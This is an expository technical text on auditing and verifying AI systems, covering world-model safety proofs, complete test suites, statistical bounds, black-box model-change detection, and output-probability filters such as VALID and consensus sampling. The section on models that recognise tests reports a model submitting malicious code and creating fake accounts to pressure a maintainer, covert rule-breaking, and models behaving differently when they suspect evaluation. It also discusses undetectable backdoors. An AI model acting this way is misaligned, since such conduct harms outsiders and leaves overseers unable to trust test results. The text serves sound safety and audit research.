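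The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of the world or definition of harm. A braking rule needs only a few equations, but no equation describes how people will react to a chatbot's medical or financial advice. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the part of the objection about the world model.

The model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps still guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. With an error probability of one in a million and ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96.5% after an hour and 42% after a day. Somebody also has to justify the figure of one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues, which keeps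 n small.

They suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can make the rule too strict to be useful. For example, if the set includes a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car that must never hit one can hardly drive through a town.

They also reply that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate models of the world. If such models are possible, people could use them for safety too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every course of events that might follow from the AI's actions, while a harmful plan needs only one that the AI can predict well. People might also be unable to read or check the AI's own model.

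Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model only makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down. But a road test uses the real road, so it can reveal a danger that nobody thought to put in a model. Test results, however, become weaker evidence of safety when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them.

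Defining harm may be the harder problem. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life. Forbidding advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for it, because the system may then reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that other approaches to AI safety also require specifying what the system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They add that a requirement on a whole system, such as "do not collide", can be easier to state than a requirement on one of its parts, such as correct object recognition.

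Recent work has made more progress on physical systems than on this dispute. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, start from known equations of motion f and train a network N to approximate them. They then prove that the two differ by at most ε everywhere in a region, by cutting the region into boxes and replacing f in each box with a linear approximation and a limit on its error. The real system then always moves as

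next state = N(state) + d, with |d| ≤ ε.

This model therefore contains the original equations, so a safety proof for the model also applies to them. But the proof compares the network with the equations, and only measurements can show whether the equations fit the real machine.

In a set of slides, Daggitt (2026) divides the problem into a model of the world, the conventional software and the neural controller. In the example, a vehicle must stay within 3 units of the middle of a road. The proof assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 and that the wind never shifts by more than 1 between steps. An auditor can test both assumptions with instruments, but not an assumption about what counts as harm.

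Progress on the verifier has been faster. Language models now write proofs about the compiled code of more than a hundred software libraries. As recently as 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described this task as needing highly specialised labour. Those proofs could rely on models of a processor and an operating system, both of which people designed and documented. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour both accurate and understandable.

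They therefore also recommend narrower targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens. If the requirement is a list of forbidden sequences, a filter in the synthesiser can check every order against it, and the proof needs no general definition of harm. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the filter will miss any dangerous sequence they leave off.

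## Testing: what a finite number of runs can show

A customer who rents a language model over the internet can only run it and look at the outputs. They can't inspect its weights or prove anything about its code, and they may not know when the supplier changes it. A finite number of runs can amount to a proof for a small deterministic program, but for anything larger it gives statistical evidence, whose strength depends on how many runs there are and how closely they resemble real use.

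### When a few runs amount to a proof

Suppose a small program, called the gate, controls the office assistant's *publish* function. The gate takes two inputs, *approve* and *request*, and each approval allows one publication.

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | approve | ok | unlocked |
| locked | request | refused | locked |
| unlocked | approve | ok | unlocked |
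| unlocked | request | published | locked |

An engineer rewrites the gate. A tester who can't see the new code, but can restart the gate before each run, wants to know whether it behaves like the old one. If the tester knows a limit on the number of states, they can find out with the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two ingredients, a state cover and a characterisation set. The state cover contains, for each state of the old system, an input sequence that leads to it. Here it consists of the empty sequence, which leads to *locked*, and *approve*, which leads to *unlocked*. The characterisation set contains sequences that tell the states apart. Here *request* is enough, because the gate responds to it differently in each state.

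If the new gate has no more states than the old one, each test consists of a sequence from the state cover, then at most one arbitrary input, then a sequence from the characterisation set. Leaving out tests that merely repeat the beginning of a longer one, three remain:

- request, request
- approve, approve, request
- approve, request, request

Suppose the new gate has at most two states and gives the same outputs as the old one in all three runs. It then behaves like the old one on every input sequence, however long:

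1. The new gate refuses a request at the start and publishes after an approval. It must be in different states at these two moments, and it has no others.
2. A request therefore reveals which of the two states the gate is in.
3. The runs try both inputs in both states and follow each with a request, so they reveal every output and every next state.
4. All of these match the table.

The argument fails if the new gate has a third state. Suppose the gate refuses the first request after a publication but lets the second one through. It needs the extra state to record that it has just published, and it passes all three tests. To allow for one extra state, the W-method inserts up to two arbitrary inputs instead of one. This gives six runs, and one of them, *approve, request, request, request*, exposes the fault.

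For this gate, each further state doubles the number of runs, so k extra states require 3·2ᵏ.

| Extra states allowed for | Runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 3.1 million |
| 40 | 3.3 trillion |

With 100 possible inputs instead of two, each extra state would multiply the work by about 100. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) states that the total length of the tests grows at most in proportion to n³·pᵏ⁺¹, where the old system has n states and p inputs and the new one may have up to k extra states. A large old system is therefore much less of a problem than uncertainty about how many extra states the new one has.

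*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) replaces the limit on the number of states with a limit on their depth. It assumes that every state of the new system can be reached by some sequence from the state cover followed by at most k inputs. Several existing methods remain complete under this assumption, which allows for many more extra states. Some limit is always necessary, because if the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a gate with a counter could behave correctly for 1,000 inputs and then publish everything.

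### Testing for containment

A new gate fails the W-method if it behaves differently from the old one in any way. A looser envelope might let an unlocked gate answer a further approval with either "ok" or "already approved", in which case the new gate only has to keep to the permitted answers.

A run now moves through pairs of states, one in the envelope and one in the new gate. If the new gate can leave the envelope, a shortest run that does so never repeats a pair, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. The envelope has two states and the new gate has at most three, so there are at most six pairs. Therefore, if the new gate can leave the envelope, some run must do so within six inputs, and testing all 64 runs of six inputs would show whether it can.

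State counting reduces this number if the tester also checks how the gate answers a request at each point of a run, and every answer is correct. A new state then can't be the partner of both *locked* and *unlocked*, because it would have to both refuse and publish in response to the same request. This leaves at most three possible pairs, so eight runs are enough, one for each sequence of three inputs, followed by a request.

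Robert Hierons's adaptive state counting (2004) also uses the answers so far to choose the next inputs. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) applies it to a two-state reference model and a three-state implementation, which takes 39 tests. When Robert Sachtleben, Hierons and colleagues later checked the method's proof in Isabelle, they found that the original description was ambiguous and that one reading could let faulty systems pass.

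When the new system is itself nondeterministic, one clean run of a test is not enough. The tester has to repeat each test until every possible response has appeared, and usually can't know when that has happened.

For systems that exchange inputs and outputs, testers often use Jan Tretmans's relation ioco, short for input-output conformance. *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output conformance simulation* (2024) defines a new system as conforming if, after any sequence of actions that the specification allows, it can produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. The new system must also accept every input at any time, which rules out version F of the office assistant, whose model had no step for receiving a "no". Silence counts as an output, so version D, which never acts, fails because the old assistant always asks or drafts after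 reading a request.

But ioco doesn't restrict what a system does after an input that the specification doesn't mention. If the old assistant had no *delete* command and the new one does, the new assistant may do anything after receiving that command and still conform. An engineer who adds a tool or a command needs a new specification for it.

### Why the limit on states is rarely known for an AI model

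*Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) explains Tretmans's testing hypothesis that some model of the assumed form adequately describes the system's behaviour. This hypothesis is reasonable for a gate with a few variables, since an engineer can often work out the maximum number of states from the amount of memory the gate uses.

The same calculation is useless for a language model. The model's next output can depend on all the text so far, so each different text may count as a different state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens. The number of states is finite, but no tester could run a suite that allows for even a tiny fraction of them. Most of these texts probably lead to similar behaviour, but relying on this would require a proof about the weights.

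Language models that sample their words also violate the assumption that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata and to automata with whole-number weights, but the tester still has to assume limits on what the new system could be. Complete test suites are therefore far better suited to the approval gate than to the model behind it.

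### What a run of clean tests rules out

Without a limit on states, a tester can draw inputs at random and count violations. Suppose each run has a probability of at least e of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The probability that N runs are all clean is then at most

(1 − e)ᴺ.

If N runs produce no failures, the tester can reject a failure rate of e or more with confidence 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, (1 − e)ᴺ must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − e), which is close to 3/e when e is small.

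| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of at least one in a million runs has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of having a lower failure rate. That chance also depends on how safe such systems usually are.

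When no run fails, this bound is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.046% on the failure rate at 99% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.5%.

Three million runs of ten seconds each take a little over eight hours when split across 1,000 copies of the system. Judging the results is harder, because nobody can read three million traces and an automatic judge makes mistakes. If the judge misses half of all violations, three million runs without an alarm rule out only rates above two in a million.

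If one run fails, the tester can't discard it and carry on. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/e runs instead of 3/e, and the tester has to choose the plan before starting. Repairing the fault produces a new version, whose count starts again at zero. To reuse the old count, the tester has to put an upper bound on how much the repair changed the output probabilities.

Even a successful test does not certify that the system stays within the audited envelope. A service with ten million runs a day would still have almost ten violations a day at a rate of just under one in a million. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so the tests can miss unsafe choices in states they never reach, as in the Poisoned Apple experiments.

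### Comparing both versions on the same inputs

An engineer who wants to know whether an update made things worse can often manage with far fewer runs by giving both versions the same inputs. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of inputs and the new one on 11%. With separate random inputs, the engineer needs about 14,700 per version for an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is proportional to the variance of the measured difference, which for separate samples is

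0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.188.

Now suppose the engineer uses the same inputs for both. On 1.5% of them only the new version fails, and on 0.5% only the old one does. All other inputs contribute nothing to the difference, and the variance falls to

0.015 + 0.005 − 0.01² = 0.020.

About 1,600 inputs are enough if both versions are tested on the same inputs. The saving from this pairing depends on the two versions failing on mostly the same inputs, as they usually do after a small update. If their failures were independent, pairing would save nothing. Random sampling of words reduces the overlap in failures, so a tester should hold the random choices fixed across both versions where possible.

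When a system is deterministic and its auditors judged each output only against its own input, pairing also saves the judges work, because the old verdict still applies wherever the new output is identical to the old one. If the versions differ on 2% of 100,000 inputs, the judges have 2,000 outputs to read. The new failure rate is at most the old failure rate plus the rate at which the two versions differ. If the versions give identical outputs on 3,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that the update has added less than 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate.

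### Testing whether two language models differ

Two runs of the same language model seldom produce the same text, so a tester has to compare probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect a number of completions from each model for the same prompts. For every pair of completions of the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two texts have the same token. They then calculate

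(average match within the old sample) + (average match within the new sample) − 2 × (average match between the samples).

If the models are the same, the result should be close to zero. The tester repeats the calculation many times with two samples from the old model to find out how large the result gets by chance.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, with an average of ten completions per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with rounded weights or hidden watermarks in their text. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

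They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A later method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one completion per prompt from the supplier. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester typically generates another 100 completions of each prompt on a trusted copy of the model and ranks the supplier's completion among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The supplier sees a stream of different prompts, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary use than the same prompt sent ten times.

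In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look at a single token. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, and query the model at the lowest temperature, which exaggerates differences between the tokens' scores. If two scores differ by d at temperature τ, the odds between the tokens are e^(d/τ). A difference of 0.01 gives odds of 1.01 to 1 at temperature 1, and about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 0.001. A tiny change in the weights can therefore turn an even split into the same answer every time.

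With five such prompts and three samples of each per check, a changed model got a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the figure was still 87%. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, about a thirtieth of what Gao and colleagues' method would cost for similar accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One supplier confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one.

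A supplier may also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The test measures how improbable each response is under the advertised model, adjusts for settings that honest suppliers vary, and counts the responses that remain very improbable. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. With the same allowance for honest variation, Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test detected no substitution in the settings where TokenRhythm compared them. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, TokenRhythm's test detected nothing even with 400 requests.

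### Why "no difference found" is not a certificate

A test can miss a difference because it uses too few samples. Suppose 100 runs of the old assistant contain no unapproved publications and 100 runs of the new one contain three. If both versions had the same failure rate, all three failures would occur in the new version's runs about 12% of the time, so a test at the 5% level finds no significant difference. Yet at 95% confidence, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 7.6%.

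More samples don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues point out that their distance can be zero for two different models. Suppose an old assistant asks and then publishes in half its runs, and skips asking and then drafts in the other half. A new assistant asks and then drafts in half its runs, and skips asking and then publishes in the other half. At each position, the two assistants choose every action equally often, so the distance is exactly zero, even though the new assistant publishes without asking half the time. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which uses the test to examine unofficial resellers of AI models, therefore warns against treating a pass as proof that a supplier is honest.

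The remedy for small samples is to reverse the null hypothesis. In an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the versions are the same, and the tester looks for evidence against it. To certify the new version, the tester has to start from the null hypothesis that it is worse by more than some ε, and reject that at a stated error level. The zero-failure bound works this way.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, include a tolerance ε but keep the ordinary direction. Their program gives both versions the same prompts, scores each response, for example for toxicity, and bets on how the scores will differ:

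1. The program starts with a wealth of 1.
2. After each batch, its wealth rises if the bet was good and falls if it was bad. The odds are such that, if the true difference is at most ε, its expected wealth never exceeds 1.
3. It reports a change if its wealth reaches 20. When the difference is at most ε, the probability of this ever happening is at most 1/20.

A tester can therefore look at the results after every batch without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. Richter and colleagues tried the test on ten versions of a Llama model whose safety training they had deliberately removed. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 samples, it detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the least altered version. If the program never reaches 20, however, the tester knows only that it found too little evidence of a change. The difference may still be larger than ε, since the program may have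 bet badly or stopped too soon.

Tests of equality also reject many versions that an auditor would accept. Version B of the office assistant, which always asks, differs clearly from A but stays within A's set of traces. These tests are therefore most useful as an alarm. A customer can use them to find out, with little effort, that a supplier has changed something and that an audit may no longer apply.

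### Differences that no efficient test can find

All these methods struggle if somebody wants to hide the difference. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious supplier can modify any model to behave differently on certain hidden inputs, which no efficient test can find just by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. For some training methods, they also proved that access to the weights and training data does not help.

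A supplier who knows the hidden inputs can still use them. The zero-failure bound holds for randomly drawn inputs but doesn't apply to inputs the supplier chooses. More tests don't solve this, because the theorem covers every test that finishes in a realistic time.

The theorem concerns deliberate tampering and does not show that ordinary fine-tuning produces such differences. It also does not rule out other kinds of evidence. A proof that covers every input covers the hidden ones too, although such proofs are feasible only for small networks. A gate that blocks every unapproved publication also works regardless of the model's input. An auditor who does not trust the supplier should rely on such a proof or gate for the most serious harms.

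### Models that recognise tests

Even without a malicious supplier, a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, examined this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

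Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, did so in none.

These figures alone can't show an auditor that the updates almost removed the behaviour, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5, though, mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

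A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning included a statement that the results were fabricated. It might not have attacked real targets.

Asking a model about its behaviour doesn't replace observing it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they gave it about four and asked about an attack, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they had it resume the task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16.

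An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gives more direct evidence that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts.

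A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken a statistical bound. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 90% of test runs. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 300 rule out a failure rate of 1%, whereas 3,000 such runs would rule out 0.1%. If the model suspects a test every time, the runs provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. Testers can't reliably measure how often a model suspects a test, because it may recognise one without saying so in its output. When asked afterwards, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of cases.

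More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios that the models examined could not reliably tell from real deployment. But an update can make a model better at recognising tests, so a scenario that was realistic enough for the audited version may not be for its successor. A tester who compares the two has to measure again whether the new version can tell the scenarios from deployment.

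## Limiting how much more probable any output can become

After an update, a tester can reuse the old count of clean runs only if there is a known limit on how much more probable any output has become. For a language model that samples its words, comparing the sets of traces the old and new models can produce doesn't provide this limit, because the old model already gives almost every text some probability.

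A probability ratio bound limits the probabilities instead. Write old(y|x) for the probability that the old version answers prompt x with output y, and new(y|x) for the same probability in the new version. The bound holds with factor c if

new(y|x) ≤ c · old(y|x) for every prompt x and every output y.

Outputs may become less probable by any amount. The factor c can't be below 1, because the probabilities of each version add up to 1, and c = 1 means the two versions are identical. If the old version's sampling procedure never picks certain improbable words, texts with those words have a probability of zero under the old version, so the new version must never write them.

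### Why the bound covers harms that nobody has named

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use such a bound to keep models from copying. They compare a model trained on a copyrighted work with a "safe" model that was not. The first model is k-near access-free if it makes no output more than 2ᵏ times as probable as the safe model does. An auditor can apply the same bound with the audited version in place of the safe model.

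As with traces, a limit on single outputs also limits every set of outputs E, such as all texts that reveal a password:

new(E|x) = Σ new(y|x) ≤ Σ c · old(y|x) = c · old(E|x),

where both sums run over the outputs y in E. Nobody has to list the members of E or even recognise them. Suppose tests of the old version ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and c = 2. The new version's failure rate on the same mix of prompts is then below 1 in 500, without a single new test. A harm that no auditor thought of also becomes at most twice as probable.

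How much protection the bound gives depends on how the old version behaves on the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print the text, so the bound doesn't prevent the other model from printing it. Similarly, if a jailbreak already works on the audited version half the time, a factor of 2 allows it to work on the modified version every time.

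Over a series of updates, the factors multiply, so twenty updates that each have a factor of 1.1 guarantee only a factor of 6.7.

### An average can hide a disaster

Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often limit a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of

log₂(new(y|x) / old(y|x))

over the outputs that the new version produces, measured in bits. Because it is an average, a rare output hardly affects it, however much more probable that output has become.

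Suppose an update raises the probability of a disastrous output from one in a billion to one in a thousand and makes every other output slightly less probable. The base-2 logarithm of the disastrous output's probability ratio is 19.9, but its weight is only 0.001, so it adds 0.0199 bits. The other outputs subtract 0.0014 bits, which leaves a divergence of 0.0185 bits. A harmless change of style can have the same divergence.

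| Update | KL divergence | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Letters begin with "Hello" 58% of the time instead of 50% | 0.0185 bits | 1.16 |
| A disaster goes from one in a billion to one in a thousand | 0.0185 bits | 1,000,000 |

Vyas and colleagues prove that a KL limit of k bits bounds the probability of every event if the logarithm of the new-to-old probability ratio is rarely far from its average. Let δ be the probability that it differs from its average by more than a fraction ε of that average. The new probability of any event is then at most 2^((1+ε)k) times the old one, plus δ. This doesn't help in the example, because the logarithm is far from its average whenever the disaster happens. For any useful ε, δ is therefore at least 0.001, the probability of the disaster itself.

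### A factor for every step

An agent or robot acts many times in one run, and an engineer may find it easier to limit the ratio for each action than for whole runs. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) works out what such a limit implies. The analysis assumes that the old policy breaks a safety rule in at most a share e of its runs, that a run has at most T steps, and that no action in any state is more than α times as probable under the new policy as under the old one.

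1. The probability of a run is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, of each action, and of each response by the environment.
2. The update changes only the T action probabilities, and each rises by a factor of at most α. The run as a whole becomes at most αᵀ times as probable.
3. Adding up all the runs that break the rule shows that the new policy breaks it with probability at most e·αᵀ.

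Nobody needs a model of the environment for this, but the environment has to stay the same.

Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of a cautious old policy gave an upper limit of e = 0.009 at very high confidence. The new policy was meant to reach the goal faster, and at each step the program replaced it with the closest policy that kept to the limit α. Each step loosens the bound by another factor of α, so Cloete and colleagues made the robot decide a tenth as often and cut the longest run to 21 steps.

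| α | Bound e·αᵀ with e = 0.009 and T = 21 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 1.05 | 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 0.097 |
| 1.25 | 0.98 |

Beyond a factor of about 1.25, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. Over the same range, limits calculated from 1,000 test runs of each new policy stayed near 0.025. The advance bound is therefore better only up to a factor of about 1.05, although it is available before anyone runs the new policy. There was also little room for improvement. At α = 1.12, the average successful run shortened from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

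The bound is so loose because it treats every action as if it had become α times as probable. That is impossible, since making one action more probable makes others less probable. At α = 1.25, the calculation in effect gives the actions at each step a total probability of 1.25, which compounds to a factor of 108 over 21 steps.

Two policies with the same α can also differ greatly in safety. At α = 100, a policy trained under the limit still had a test-based limit of about 0.025 and needed only 12.0 steps. The average path of another policy, trained without regard to the hazard and then adjusted to the same α, went straight through the hazard.

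The method works only if the old policy varies its actions. If the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, the ratio of new to old probability is infinite for any other action the new policy might take, so the new policy can't change in that state.

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a per-token limit is impractical for long texts because the increases multiply. If every token may become 1% more probable, a text of 1,000 tokens may become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as probable. To keep the whole text from becoming more than twice as probable, each token could become at most about 0.07% more probable. A token with a probability of 50% could then rise to no more than 50.03%, and almost any useful fine-tuning changes some tokens by more than that.

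The actual ratio for a whole text is often far smaller than this worst case, because some of its tokens become more probable and others less. A program can calculate the ratio by multiplying the token probabilities under each model and dividing one product by the other. It can check each text this way just before delivery, so nobody has to search all possible texts for the largest ratio.

### VALID: a limit that holds for every prompt

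Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this kind of filter to keep a chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, combines a capable main model with a small guide model. The guide was trained only on texts about the permitted subject and is never given the user's prompt. N denotes the number of tokens in an answer y.

1. The main model writes an answer y to the prompt x.
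2. The program divides the probability of y under the main model by its probability under the guide.
3. If the ratio is at most 2^(kN), where k is a setting the company chooses, the user receives y.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The theorem states that for every prompt x, the probability that the system answers with y is at most

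T · 2^(kN) · guide(y).

The proof bounds the probability that each attempt delivers y. If the filter rejects y, that probability is zero. If the filter accepts y, that probability is at most the main model's probability of writing y, which is at most 2^(kN)·guide(y). Summing over at most T attempts gives the factor T.

The formula contains neither the prompt nor the main model, so no prompt can push the probability of y above the limit. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model very likely to write y, the ratio rises and the filter rejects the answer. The company can also replace the main model as often as it likes and keep the certificate, as with a filter for a physical controller, although the filter may reject more of a new model's answers.

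Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. For 95% of the off-topic samples, the limit was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for any prompt. The medical system paired a main model of 8 billion parameters with a guide of 184 million.

The filter's effect on accuracy was measured with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correctly answered only if the main model chose the right option and the filter accepted the correct written answer.

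| Limit on each off-topic test text | Score on PubMedQA |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The guide scores the answer without the question. Emde and colleagues describe a tax adviser that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. VALID might accept the same answer to "How often should I shower?" They also warn that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it can't be relied on to reject a wrong dose.

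### A limit on each text is not a limit on all of them

Emde and colleagues illustrate their certificate with a company that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. They recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. At 315 million requests a year, a single text with that probability would appear about 0.3 times a year.

But the certificate limits the probability of each off-topic text separately, while the company cares about their total probability. If the test set contains 10,000 off-topic texts, their limits add up to 10⁻⁵, which allows about 3,150 off-topic responses a year. The real number of off-topic texts is far larger. For example, a paragraph of advice on tax fraud with 30 places where either of two words would do has 2³⁰ versions, just over a billion. A chatbot that answered every request with one of these versions, chosen at random, would give each a probability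 below 10⁻⁹, so it would meet the limit without ever answering on topic.

Emde and colleagues recognise that the right quantity to bound, in principle, is the total probability of all forbidden texts, but they call it intractable because the set of such texts is enormous and hard to describe. They therefore certify the worst text in a finite test set.

A fixed factor c also limits the total, since the sum over E is at most c·old(E|x). VALID's factor, however, grows with the length of the text. In the medical test, the value of k that best separated on-topic from off-topic texts was 5.35, so the factor for a 20-token answer is 2¹⁰⁷, or about 10³². Limiting the total for such answers would require showing that the guide gives all off-topic texts of that length a combined probability far below 10⁻³².

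An engineer could instead use the audited model as the guide, give it the prompt, and replace 2^(kN) with a fixed factor c. The same proof then shows that no output is more than T·c times as probable as it is under the audited model.

### Consensus sampling

A more refined method of this kind comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It takes several models, of which at least s are safe, without needing to know which ones. With one old model, one new model and s = 1, it works like this:

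1. Pick the old or the new model at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability of this answer under both models.
3. Deliver the answer with a probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by their average.
4. Otherwise start again. After R rounds without a delivery, abstain.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.02 under the old model and 0.06 under the new one. The lower probability is half the average of 0.04, so the program delivers the answer half the times it comes up. The disastrous answer rose from a probability of one in a billion to one in a thousand, so the program delivers it about two in every million times it comes up.

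In each round, the program draws y with probability equal to the average of old(y|x) and new(y|x), then delivers it with probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by that average. The average cancels out, so a round delivers y with probability min(old(y|x), new(y|x)). Over R rounds, the probability of delivering y is therefore at most R·old(y|x). This is a probability ratio bound with c = R, so the risk of any harm is at most R times the old model's. For more than two models, Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

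Each round delivers an output with probability Z, the overlap between the old and new models, which is the sum of min(old(y|x), new(y|x)) over all outputs y. Z is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. The program abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ.

The theorem's factor R is often larger than necessary. The same calculation gives the tighter factor (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z.

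| Overlap Z | Rounds R | Probability of abstaining | Limit on risk from the theorem | More exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2.8% | 10 times the old | 3.2 times the old |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99.0% | 10 times the old | almost 10 times the old |
| 0.001 | 3,565 | 2.8% | 3,565 times the old | 972 times the old |

The system nearly always answers and the risk rises little when the overlap is 0.3, but when the overlap is 0.001, the system either refuses almost everything or allows a risk nearly a thousand times the old one.

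Kalai and colleagues also prove that a malicious supplier with complete control of the new model can only choose one of R answers drawn from the old model or make the system abstain. The guarantee therefore covers hidden backdoors that no efficient test could find, provided the old model is safe on the prompts that trigger them. The supplier can still make the service useless simply by having the new model write answers that the old one never would.

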